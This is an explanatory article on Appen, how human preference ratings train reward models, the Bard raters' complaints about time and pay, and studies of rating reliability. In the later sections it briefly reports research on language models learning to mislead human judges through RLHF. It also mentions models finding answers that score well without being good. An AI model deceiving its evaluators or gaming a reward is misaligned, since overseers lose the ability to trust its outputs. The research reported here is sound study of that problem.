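# Appen and the quality of human ratings used to train language models

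## What Appen supplies and how ratings train a language model

Appen is an Australian company that recruits people around the world to produce and judge data for AI developers. The linguist Julie Vonwiller founded it in Sydney in 1996. It began with speech and language data, and by 2003 it was also rating search results, according to the timeline in Appen's *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*. A search rater looks at a query and a result and scores how well the result serves the query, following the search company's guidelines. Appen came to supply many of Google's search raters, according to *Appen faces $82.8 Million contract termination from Google*, from the trade news site PPC Land. In 2019 Appen bought Figure Eight, a San Francisco company whose software split labelling jobs into small tasks and distributed them to online workers.

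Appen now also supplies similar judgments of chatbot answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that the ratings suggest people prefer. The quality of the choices limits how well the method works. In 2023, some Appen raters working on Google's chatbot Bard complained publicly about the conditions under which they rated answers.

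Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) puts its crowd at more than a million contractors, in over 200 countries and territories and speaking over 500 languages. These figures are imprecise, and the headline figures on the company's sales page, *Human data for frontier AI*, are 170 countries and 235 languages. The million contractors also cannot all have steady work. Appen's half-year accounts (2026) give crowd service costs of $54.3 million for January to June 2026 (all sums here are in US dollars), which would come to about $54 per contractor for the six months. Most of them presumably do little or no work in a given month.

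### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a language model at what altitude water boils at 90 °C, and the model produces two answers. Answer A correctly gives roughly 3,000 metres, with a single line of explanation, while Answer B gives roughly 1,000 metres, with a fluent paragraph about air pressure. A rater (a person paid to judge a model's answers) sees the two side by side and chooses one, and this choice is called a preference rating.

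Raters sometimes rank more than two answers at once. Google Cloud, in an explanation for business customers, says the developer then splits each ranking into all possible pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer. A ranking of five answers yields ten pairs.

The developer uses the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

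P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's is 1 point higher, and 88% if A's is 2 points higher. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

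The reward model's scores are close to arbitrary at first. For each pair, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rater's choice more probable, minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all pairs. If a rater chose B because it read better, training still raises B's score relative to A's. The formula has no term for who the rater was, what they knew or how long they looked. If raters split 70 to 30 in favour of A, the best-fitting gap in scores is about 0.85, whether careful raters disagreed or many of them clicked at random.

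The language model itself changes only after the reward model has been trained. It writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because with enough training the language model will find answers that score well without being good. Raters don't need to look at any of these answers. Their judgment reaches the language model only through the reward model, which has to generalize from their choices to answers they never saw.

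Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the practical assumption that the best preference data come from answers by the latest version of the model in training. Ratings of an older version lose some of their value, so a developer that relies on human feedback has reason to keep buying it. Lambert also notes that many teams new to RLHF use no human data, relying instead on ratings by other AI models or on a reward model that somebody else has trained.

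### Training, evaluation and written answers

A developer can also collect choices between A and B to evaluate a model without training on them. For example, it might have raters compare this month's chatbot with last month's on a thousand prompts and count how often the new one wins. A careless rating may then mislead the people who decide on the release, but it doesn't change the model. If the rating is instead used to train a reward model, it slightly shifts the reward model's scores, and so affects the chatbot trained on those scores. The rater's screen could look identical in both cases, so the task alone doesn't show how the developer will use the ratings.

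Search ratings were traditionally used for evaluation. In a post on scoring with written criteria, Appen says the same sort of judgment is increasingly used in live training too. Anyone who claims that bad ratings made a particular chatbot worse still has to establish whether those ratings were used to train it or only to evaluate it.

Appen sells written example answers as a separate product. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes the ideal answer to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like it. Appen's *Supervised Fine-Tuning Demonstrations* presents this step as coming before RLHF and setting the baseline that RLHF refines. Whoever writes the answer about boiling water has to know it or look it up, while someone choosing between A and B only has to recognise the better answer. Recognising it isn't much easier for a person who doesn't know how fast the boiling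 point falls with altitude.

Real projects combine all of these methods. For one unnamed technology company, contributors held conversations with five versions of a model in more than 70 dialects, ranked the replies for qualities such as accuracy and fluency, and rewrote the ones that fell short. Appen describes the project in *Improving Multilingual LLM Performance with Supervised Fine-Tuning* and reports over 250,000 rows of dialogue. It checked the raters by inserting test questions with known answers. According to Appen, the rankings showed the customer how the model performed in each dialect, and the rewritten replies became fine-tuning data. Appen doesn't mention a reward model, so the project may not be RLHF in the strict sense, even though Appen advertises it under "human preference rankings".

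### Who decides what

The developer usually writes the guidelines, chooses the prompts and decides what to do with the ratings. The supplier finds, screens, trains, pays and manages the raters. Appen's most detailed public example is its work for Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Appen describes this work in *How Cohere Scaled Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Enterprise LLMs*.

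Cohere designed the program and named it PANDA Plus. Each task showed a rater two answers from Cohere's model, Command. The rater chose the more helpful or better aligned one, explained the choice, and could edit an answer to bring it closer to the ideal. Appen supplied 200 raters working in US English and connected its rating tool to the live model, so judgments came back in near real time. This fits the preference Lambert describes for fresh answers. The raters logged over 2,400 hours in 12 weeks, or about an hour a week each.

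Appen writes that the project, "unlike traditional annotation pipelines", put handling time and fidelity above throughput, and that this meant adjusting the raters' incentives and pace. This implies that ordinary projects put throughput first. Appen calls these raters experts, but the qualification it stresses in recruiting them is earlier experience with language models and RLHF, unlike the professional expertise of the doctors and lawyers it advertises in *Subject Matter Expert RLHF*. Appen reports that the ratings went into several training runs for Command, but it gives no figure for how often the raters agreed with one another or how much the model improved.

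The division of labour also makes responsibility less clear. Appen sets the raters' pay, but that pay has to come out of the price its customer agreed to. Crowd service costs, presumably mostly contractors' pay, were about 45 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 50 cents a year earlier. If a customer wants a large batch quickly and cheaply, Appen can accept a lower margin or pay the raters less.

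### Customers, revenue and what they leave open

Appen names some of its customers but discloses little about most of its work. Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Pinterest, Salesforce, Oracle, Adobe and Best Buy among the brands it has served since 1996, without linking any of them to RLHF. Cohere is the only named customer whose preference ratings the report describes. On its sales page, Appen claims 80% of "leading LLM builders" as customers but does not list them or define "leading". In the 2022 entry of its timeline, headed "ChatGPT & RLHF", Appen says its annotators trained reward models that "shaped modern conversational AI", but it names no model or developer. It is fair to conclude that Appen has done RLHF work for several years, but an outsider cannot work out what share of the world's preference ratings it has handled.

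Appen's accounts don't show how much of its revenue comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because Appen reports revenue from "generative AI" without separating out RLHF. That category includes human feedback for general language models, code written or labelled for training, and training data for video generation.

| Period | Revenue ($m) | Of which Appen China ($m) | Share from top five customers | Share from generative AI |
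|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 234.3 | 58.9 | 67.3% | 22% |
| 2025 | 230.8 | 102.9 | 74.3% | 33% |
| First half of 2026 | 119.9 | 76.2 | 67.9% | 29% |

For the first half of 2026, the generative AI share comes to about $35 million. If Appen books all its RLHF work under that heading, RLHF accounts for at most that much, and possibly much less.

The fourth column of the table shows why losing a single customer can severely disrupt the company, as happened when Google left in 2024. Google told Appen on 20 January that it was ending their contract after a strategic review and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen said in *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had no prior knowledge of the decision. Google had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's revenue for that year, which Business News Australia gives as $273 million, down from $388.5 million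 in 2022. Many of the people on the contract rated search results, so the sum is a poor guide to what Google had been spending on chatbot feedback. Appen's revenue fell by 14.2% in 2024, mainly because it lost the contract. Excluding Google, revenue rose by 16%. In *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025), Appen attributes much of that rise to generative AI projects.

Since then the growth has come from Appen China, which also covers Japan and Korea. Its revenue rose by 75% in 2025 and by 80% in the first half of 2026, when it made up 64% of the group's total. The rest of the company, Appen Global, shrank by 27% in that half and made an operating loss. Appen (2026) attributed the Chinese growth in 2025 mostly to language-model projects, including work for Chinese technology companies expanding abroad, and again named generative AI as the driver in 2026. The figures fit that explanation only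 loosely, because between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 the group's generative AI revenue grew by about $10 million, while the China division's revenue grew by $34 million. Either generative AI work outside China fell steeply, or much of the Chinese growth came from something else. Appen also mentions rising sales of ready-made datasets in China, which require no new rating.

Because of this shift, the Bard raters' complaint is limited evidence about Appen today. They worked on a contract that ended in March 2024, and Appen no longer runs projects for that customer. Almost two-thirds of Appen's revenue now comes from a division whose raters it publishes very little about.

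The newest figures come from the quarterly report of 29 October 2026. Quartr's *Appen Q3 2026 TU earnings summary*, an automated digest by a financial data firm, gives revenue of $73.9 million for July to September, up 34% on the year before. Both China and the rest of the company contributed to the growth. Appen now expects to land in the lower half of its full-year forecast of $270–300 million. It said it kept that range because projects can start at short notice and grow quickly.

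## The Google raters' complaint about pay, time and training

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had rated for Google for ten years, made much of the raters' public case. The Alphabet Workers Union organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, and in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023) he put the complaint bluntly: "Poor working conditions will equal a poor-quality product and a dangerous future." Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

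1. Raters lacked the time, pay and training to check the answers they judged.
2. People in that position often judge wrongly.
3. Their errors shape the model.

Therefore the model becomes less accurate and less safe.

Raters could describe their time, pay and training first-hand, but they knew little about what happened to their ratings afterwards. The contractors Alba interviewed for Bloomberg didn't know where the answers on their screens came from or where their feedback went (*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors who say they're overworked*, 2023).

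### Three minutes for an answer

Alba spoke to six current Google contract workers and saw some of their written instructions. Workers had begun receiving AI tasks as early as January 2023, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. One Appen rater had recently compared two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. Michelle Curtis, also at Appen, described a similar mix of tasks to the journalist Matteo Wong for an *Atlantic* article, which Low (2023) reposted in *Why America*. She might check a chatbot's description of a praying mantis or pick the better of two birthday poems, and she never knew what would come next.

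The instructions set deadlines as short as three minutes. Stackhouse said that raters often had two or three minutes for answers that took ten to verify. He had earlier told *The Register* about a two-minute limit on a task that would take fifteen, as Meyer (2023) reported in *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*. The three-minute figure is the most reliable because it comes from documents rather than a rater's estimate, but it is the shortest deadline, not the typical one, and none of the raters gave an average.

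A short time limit matters more for some answers than for others. One prompt requested the best words from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, and the answer listed "wagon" once and "WOKE" 42 times. A rater can see in a second that this is bad, although in a hurry they might not notice that "wagon" is wrong too, because the letters include no n. Rating a birthday poem needs no research either. But a rater may have to find and read a source before judging the accuracy of an answer about a drug or a state law. The raters' claim is convincing for answers of this sort but probably fails for many others, and the published accounts don't give the proportion of each kind.

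At $14 an hour, the lowest rate in Alba's report, checking an answer for three minutes cost $0.70 in wages. Checking it for fifteen minutes would have cost $3.50, adding $280,000 over 100,000 answers. Google was already paying Appen tens of millions of dollars a year, so it could presumably have afforded longer checks on some subjects, such as medicine, even if it kept the short limit for poems.

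Stackhouse said slow raters also risked losing work, because an automated system could lock their accounts for low productivity. They then got no paid tasks until someone dealt with the lockout days or weeks later. Raters could hand back a task that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also trigger a lockout. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets. It also told Alba that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews, which makes the denial hard to weigh because Google was describing a process that it said another company ran. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

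### Pay below Google's minimum for contractors

Curtis earned $14.50 an hour in 2023, up from $12.75 before the raters' first ever raise that January. Google had promised its vendors' staff and contractors at least $15. A Google spokesperson told Wong that the standard did not cover raters, because they worked part-time from home, could serve several companies at once and had no access to Google's systems or campuses. Armughan Ahmad, then Appen's chief executive, told Wong through a spokesperson that Appen "complies with minimum wages" and was investing in better training and benefits. Google and Appen addressed whether the pay was lawful or fair, but not whether it was enough to get careful work.

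Low pay also supports the raters' argument less than lack of time does. A rater paid $30 an hour still can't verify a claim in three minutes if checking it takes fifteen. Poor wages might drive away good raters or make the remaining ones careless, but Stackhouse said most of his colleagues rated as accurately as they could in the time they had. If he was right, a raise alone would have made little difference to the ratings.

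### Instructions that tolerated small errors

Google gave its search raters a 176-page guide. Curtis told Wong that for chatbot answers she had a few sentences or paragraphs of vague instructions, and sometimes only a few minutes to absorb them before the time for the task ran out.

Under the guidelines that Alba saw, raters were to judge helpfulness by qualities such as specificity, coherence and freshness of information. They also had to make sure that an answer contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but were to rely on what they already knew or on a "quick web search". The instructions for helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

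In one worked example, the sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early, and the guidelines classed the error as minor. That is defensible in a rating of helpfulness, since most people who ask who Jackson was don't need the date of one film. But Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former AI ethicist at Google, told Alba that such errors were troubling even when they seemed small, because chatbots would appear to be giving correct details when they were not.

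Another example covered the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A wrong dose could hurt someone, but the task may have been easier than it sounds. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* includes a task from the same instructions in which raters received a question, the chatbot's answer, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the text might misrepresent the evidence or add to it. If the lisinopril example worked the same way, a rater needed no medical training to compare the dose in the answer with the dose in the source. They would have needed training to notice, for example, that the dose was unsuitable for a patient with kidney disease.

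Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been training the model for tone, presentation and other attributes rather than accuracy. This would explain why the guidelines didn't require a rigorous fact check, but it fits less well with the instruction to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate. Raters who didn't know where their feedback went could also hardly tell which attribute mattered. Google added that it had other ways of improving accuracy and that ratings did not directly affect its models' output. Those points concern the effect of mistaken ratings and don't address whether raters had time to avoid them.

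For factual answers, the written instructions support what the raters said about time and the depth of checking. Some deadlines were a few minutes long, and the guidelines asked for no more than a quick search. There is less evidence about training, and most of it comes from the raters themselves.

### The letter, the dismissals and the reinstatement

Appen raters had been organising with the union since 2021. In May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the senators holding a hearing on rules for AI. He warned that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. On 31 May, just over two weeks later, Appen emailed Stackhouse, Curtis and four other raters to say it was ending their employment because of "business conditions".

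The union suspected retaliation. On 14 June it filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, naming Google and Appen as joint employers. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), Appen's raters had also faced a ban on discussing the dismissals and threats that wages might fall if they unionised. Wong reported that six days before the dismissals, Appen had sent an email praising "record-high production levels" and again offering bonuses for extra hours, which gave the union's suspicion some support. But Appen's revenue had fallen the year before, which might also explain the dismissals.

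On 23 June Appen told all six that it would reinstate them with back pay, as the Alphabet Workers Union announced in *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Ahmad told Wong that business needs had changed, and that Appen's policy was not to discriminate against employees for protected labour activity. Google said that it was "simply not the employer" of these workers and that the dispute was between them and Appen. The reinstatement came nine days after the charges, presumably too soon for the board to have decided them.

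The raters' circumstances affect how much weight to give their testimony, though they don't show how well anyone rated. The contractors who spoke to Alba anonymously feared losing their jobs. The two Appen raters who spoke most openly were union members, who had a reason to stress the worst conditions. Raters who were content with the job, or too frightened to talk, are largely missing from the record.

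Stackhouse took the complaint to Washington again on 13 September, when the Senate held a forum on AI. The same day, a group of lawmakers wrote to nine AI companies, including Google, about the treatment of data workers, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023).

### Google's raters after Appen

When Google decided to end its contract with Appen in early 2024, Toni Allen, an officer of the Alphabet Workers Union, urged people to listen to the raters before the same thing happened elsewhere. Much of it has since happened at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose US staff rate answers for Google's AI products, including Gemini, the successor to Bard.

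Pay there was somewhat better. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour in 2025 (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). "Super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages.

Data workers were still complaining about time in 2025. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July of that year and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker, who was on Google projects through a GlobalLogic subcontractor, checked facts all day and had five minutes for each task. Someone at Telus, another of Google's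 suppliers, said that minutes beyond the estimate went unpaid, which would give raters a reason to rush.

The survey's headline figure is that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training, but this includes 37% who said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. A large share, 46%, still reported it several times a week or more. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Respondents named 28 employers, including Appen, and some did search rating or content moderation and never judged a chatbot's answers. The survey is good evidence that the complaint outlived Appen's contract, but it doesn't reliably measure how many raters share it.

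In late 2024, Google changed its own policy on rater expertise. It had encouraged raters to skip a specialised answer if they lacked "critical expertise" in the subject, but now asked them to rate the parts they understood. Responding to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google said that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, and that raters without the expertise could still give feedback on such things as formatting. That is reasonable if Google uses their ratings only for formatting. If it counts a rater's overall judgment as a judgment of the whole answer, the old rule was a safeguard, because it let someone who knew no chemistry leave a chemistry answer to somebody who did.

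GlobalLogic's best-known dispute is about labour conditions, not the quality of ratings. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, and other union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions on the company's social channels. GlobalLogic then restricted the use of those channels and fired Levario in February. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union filed a complaint with the labour board. Google again replied that Hitachi, not Google, employed the workers. A later restriction is relevant to the workers' judgment. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic had forbidden content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while it expected them to be 97% accurate.

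### Appen's workers in the Philippines and Kenya

Most of the 2025 evidence about Appen itself concerns other kinds of work. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers against labour standards, gave Appen 4 out of 10 after assessing its site at Imus in the Philippines, where about 1,400 people processed data. With Appen's agreement, Fairwork's researchers visited the site, collected 129 survey responses, interviewed 14 workers and reviewed company documents. They did not aim for a representative sample.

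| Principle | Points (of 2) | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | Basic pay of about ₱644 a day against a legal minimum of ₱560; no proof of a living wage |
| Conditions | 0 | High strain from speed and quality targets; no paid leave in the first year |
| Contracts | 0 | Jobs tied to a client's project; unpaid time off when work runs short |
| Management | 2 | Rules against harassment; appeals against dismissals and quality audits |
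| Representation | 1 | A monthly staff forum, but no proof of collective bargaining |

A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence that Appen met the standard, which doesn't show that Appen broke it. Some of the details are still hard to excuse. On certain projects, workers had to log eight hours of active "tool time" to qualify for a paid break, and the clock counted them as idle after two minutes without activity. A woman who tagged thousands of images a day said that colleagues would tap her mouse while she went to the toilet. This kind of tracking records whether somebody is clicking, so a rater who stopped to read a source would look idle.

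Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year and more counselling, set up the staff forum, clarified how workers could appeal against quality audits, and stopped using the monitoring software Time Doctor. But the staff at Imus labelled images and moderated content, and Fairwork did not describe any of them rating language models. Fairwork's score therefore measures labour conditions at one site, and doesn't show whether Appen's remote raters have enough time to compare two chatbot answers.

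The Kenyan allegations have even less to do with preference ratings. In June 2025, workers in Nairobi told the Australian broadcaster 7 News that Appen had asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents (*Australia: Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations*, 2025). Appen replied that it required informed consent for image projects and paid at least $2.00 an hour in Kenya, against a legal minimum of $0.73. It also denied locking a worker out of his account for talking to the programme, citing his login records.

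The journalists asked how Appen could guarantee an hourly rate for work it pays by the task, and reported that the company could not explain. Any such guarantee depends on how long Appen assumes a task will take. A worker who needs longer must either hurry or earn less than $2.00 an hour.

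## Whether hurried raters judge well, and what their errors do to a model

The only way to find out whether poor working conditions produce poor ratings is to measure the ratings. Reliability is the easiest to measure. It is how consistently different raters, or one rater at two times, give the same judgment. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, such as accuracy, and it is harder to check. If two raters compare the answers about boiling water and both choose B, the wrong one, because it is better written, their ratings agree perfectly but don't measure accuracy.

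Raw agreement also overstates reliability, since raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater picks A half the time, they would both pick A by chance on 25% of items and both pick B on another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. If they actually agree on 75% of items, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

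Raters can prefer an answer despite serious factual errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and 377 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the answers in pairs. The workers had excellent records and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. They still rated long answers with several major factual errors, including one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, above short correct ones. The long answers scored 1025 to the short ones' 970 on the Elo scale used in chess, which means they would take about 58% of the points, counting a tie as half.

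Twenty raters with master's degrees reversed that order, scoring the short correct answers at 1029 and the long wrong ones at 892. Their agreement with the Mechanical Turk workers, measured by kappa, was only 0.08. Two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, had a kappa of 0.51 with each other but only 0.09 and 0.14 with the raters who had degrees. Both favoured longer answers, so some of their agreement probably came from that shared bias.

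### How suppliers check raters

Test questions are good at catching people who click at random. With two options per question, a random clicker has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and a 0.6% chance of getting at least sixteen out of twenty.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question needs a nearly certain answer and has to look like the rest of the work. They tried two kinds on 90 people recruited online. One kind used ordinary pairs of answers on which a reward model was very confident, and the other contained a giveaway instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Success on the ordinary pairs better predicted how accurately a person handled the remaining tasks.

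Test questions are also limited in what they can catch because they need a clear right answer. Pairs with a clear right answer tend to be easy, so a rater can pass every test and still choose badly when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. If the supplier instead uses a pair on which careful people split evenly, it can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one.

Suppliers can also give the same item to several raters and take the majority answer. This catches one person's mistake but misses any that most of the raters share, and it can make an honest minority view look like an error. It also fails if raters hand the work to the same chatbot. Meyer reported in 2023 that many Mechanical Turk workers had started using AI to label. Their answers might agree with one another and pass the test questions too.

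An audit, in which a reviewer repeats or inspects a sample of the work, can catch mistakes that raters share if the reviewer has more time or knows more, but the reviewer may also be biased. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), in-house staff paid by the hour reviewed conversations by outside workers paid per conversation. The researchers worried that the reviewers might favour their own group's work. They found that 74% of the rejected conversations had also drawn an automated comment showing that the worker hadn't followed the instructions on complexity, which supports those rejections. The rest depended on the reviewers' judgment alone.

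Appen publishes no general figures on how many raters fail its test questions or how often its raters agree. Former employees told CNBC (2023) that the company's troubles were partly due to years of weak quality control. One former department manager said people had labelled rows of data with automated tools when customers thought they were buying manual work. He said customers often didn't get the "clean data set" they expected and left for competitors. His business unit, he said, shrank from more than 250 clients to fewer than 100 in 18 months. Appen replied that it had won 89 new clients in the first half of 2023. The manager spoke anonymously, and customers were also cutting their spending for other reasons at the time. His complaint is weak evidence about preference ratings because it concerned data labelling in general.

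By 2026 Appen was using AI for some of the checking. The chief executive's address in Appen's *2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026) mentions "AI quality agents" that improve annotation accuracy, and AI-assisted interviews that validate contributors' performance and give them immediate feedback. It gives no error rates before or after the change. Such agents could well catch skipped instructions or careless work, but it is less clear that they should overrule a rater on a disputed preference. In the same address Appen warned shareholders that training on AI-generated data can make models worse. If an agent routinely overrules raters, some of the "human" data will be the agent's output.

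### The effect of pay

Higher pay doesn't reliably buy more careful work. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher rates on Mechanical Turk got people to do more work but not better work, a result that *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* cites. People on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them more. The method of payment mattered more than the rate, and workers who had to complete a quota did better work for less money than those paid by the piece.

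Bonuses for quality are more promising. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in randomised experiments that they helped on some tasks but not others. A bonus can help only if extra effort would improve the answer and the payer can recognise a good one. Workers may also treat an ordinary fee as a bonus, because they expect the customer to reject poor work. But *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* found that financial incentives can be used to trade quality for speed.

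How the Bard raters' time was counted therefore matters more than their hourly rate. In the letter that CNBC quotes, Ed Stackhouse wrote that Google's raters worked under an "Average Estimated Time" model, and that this led them to "spot check only a handful of facts". If Appen paid for the estimated time and not the time a rater actually took, the hourly wage worked like a fee per task, and a raise would not have removed the reason to hurry. A rater on $14.50 an hour who spent six minutes on a task estimated at three would have earned $7.25 an hour.

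### The effect of time limits

Some of the most direct experiments on time limits took place on CrowdFlower, the platform later renamed Figure Eight, which Appen now owns. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had crowd workers judge how relevant documents were to a search topic, and compared their judgments with those of expert assessors. The fuller account by Maddalena, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a median of 13 seconds per document when there was no limit. In a second experiment, the document disappeared after a set time:

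| Time the document stayed visible | Kappa with experts, US workers | Kappa with experts, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

All the workers had the longest limits first, while they were still learning the task, which probably makes 30 seconds look worse than it was. But in a follow-up with one limit throughout, 15 seconds still scored slightly higher than 30, at 0.50 against 0.48. When workers had to wait the full time before answering, results were best at 25 to 30 seconds. Maddalena and colleagues concluded that time limits had improved the judgments overall, perhaps because they discouraged distraction.

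So a deadline isn't harmful in itself, and by this standard three minutes is plenty of time to judge a birthday poem. But these workers had everything they needed on the screen, while someone checking a drug dose has to look it up. Allen et al. (2023) cite a study of clinical decisions in which searching the web for medical information improved accuracy by 32%, but by only 6% as time pressure increased. That result is much closer to what the Bard raters said about factual answers.

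People also judge poorly when the evidence is in front of them but too long to read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, and a language model argued for one of the answers. Most of the judges described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read carefully in three minutes.

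The judges earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. On average they used the whole three minutes, so they earned between $30 and $60 an hour, at least twice what Appen paid for Bard ratings. Even with good pay and a bonus for accuracy, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answers, so the questions were answerable.

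For answers that take research or long reading, the experiments therefore support the Bard raters' complaint about time better than their complaint about pay.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Careful people with plenty of time can still give unstable ratings if they have no settled view of what they are rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common, especially for questions about values. They recommend that developers check whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

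An analysis of two research datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, compared ratings that the same person had given to very similar material, on scales up to 100. It counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like confusion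 about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are the researchers' own judgements, and the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

Ratings also varied with a prompt's wording. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and 17% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

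In PluriHarms, such errors didn't fall equally in both directions, which makes them matter more. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper also describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves had given equal numbers of ratings.

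Two people may hold different but stable views about what is harmful, and a developer who removes one of them loses a legitimate opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore compare each rater with themselves and not with the majority. They also accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. But their filter could still remove a point of view by accident, since the inconsistent raters were also the more permissive ones. Someone who weighs the details of each prompt has much more room to be inconsistent than someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can change the outcome, but not that the filtered verdicts are more correct. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

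Inattention doesn't fully explain the results, because the inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits couldn't predict who would be inconsistent either, so a supplier would have to repeat some items to identify those raters. Even repetition wouldn't expose a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on", because the ratings would be reliable even though they weren't valid.

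### When errors cancel out

Raters' mistakes don't necessarily carry over to the model. If five raters judge the same pair independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority will be right 98% of the time. Among Maddalena's US workers without a time limit, agreement with the experts rose from an average kappa of 0.39 for single workers to 0.50 for the majority of five.

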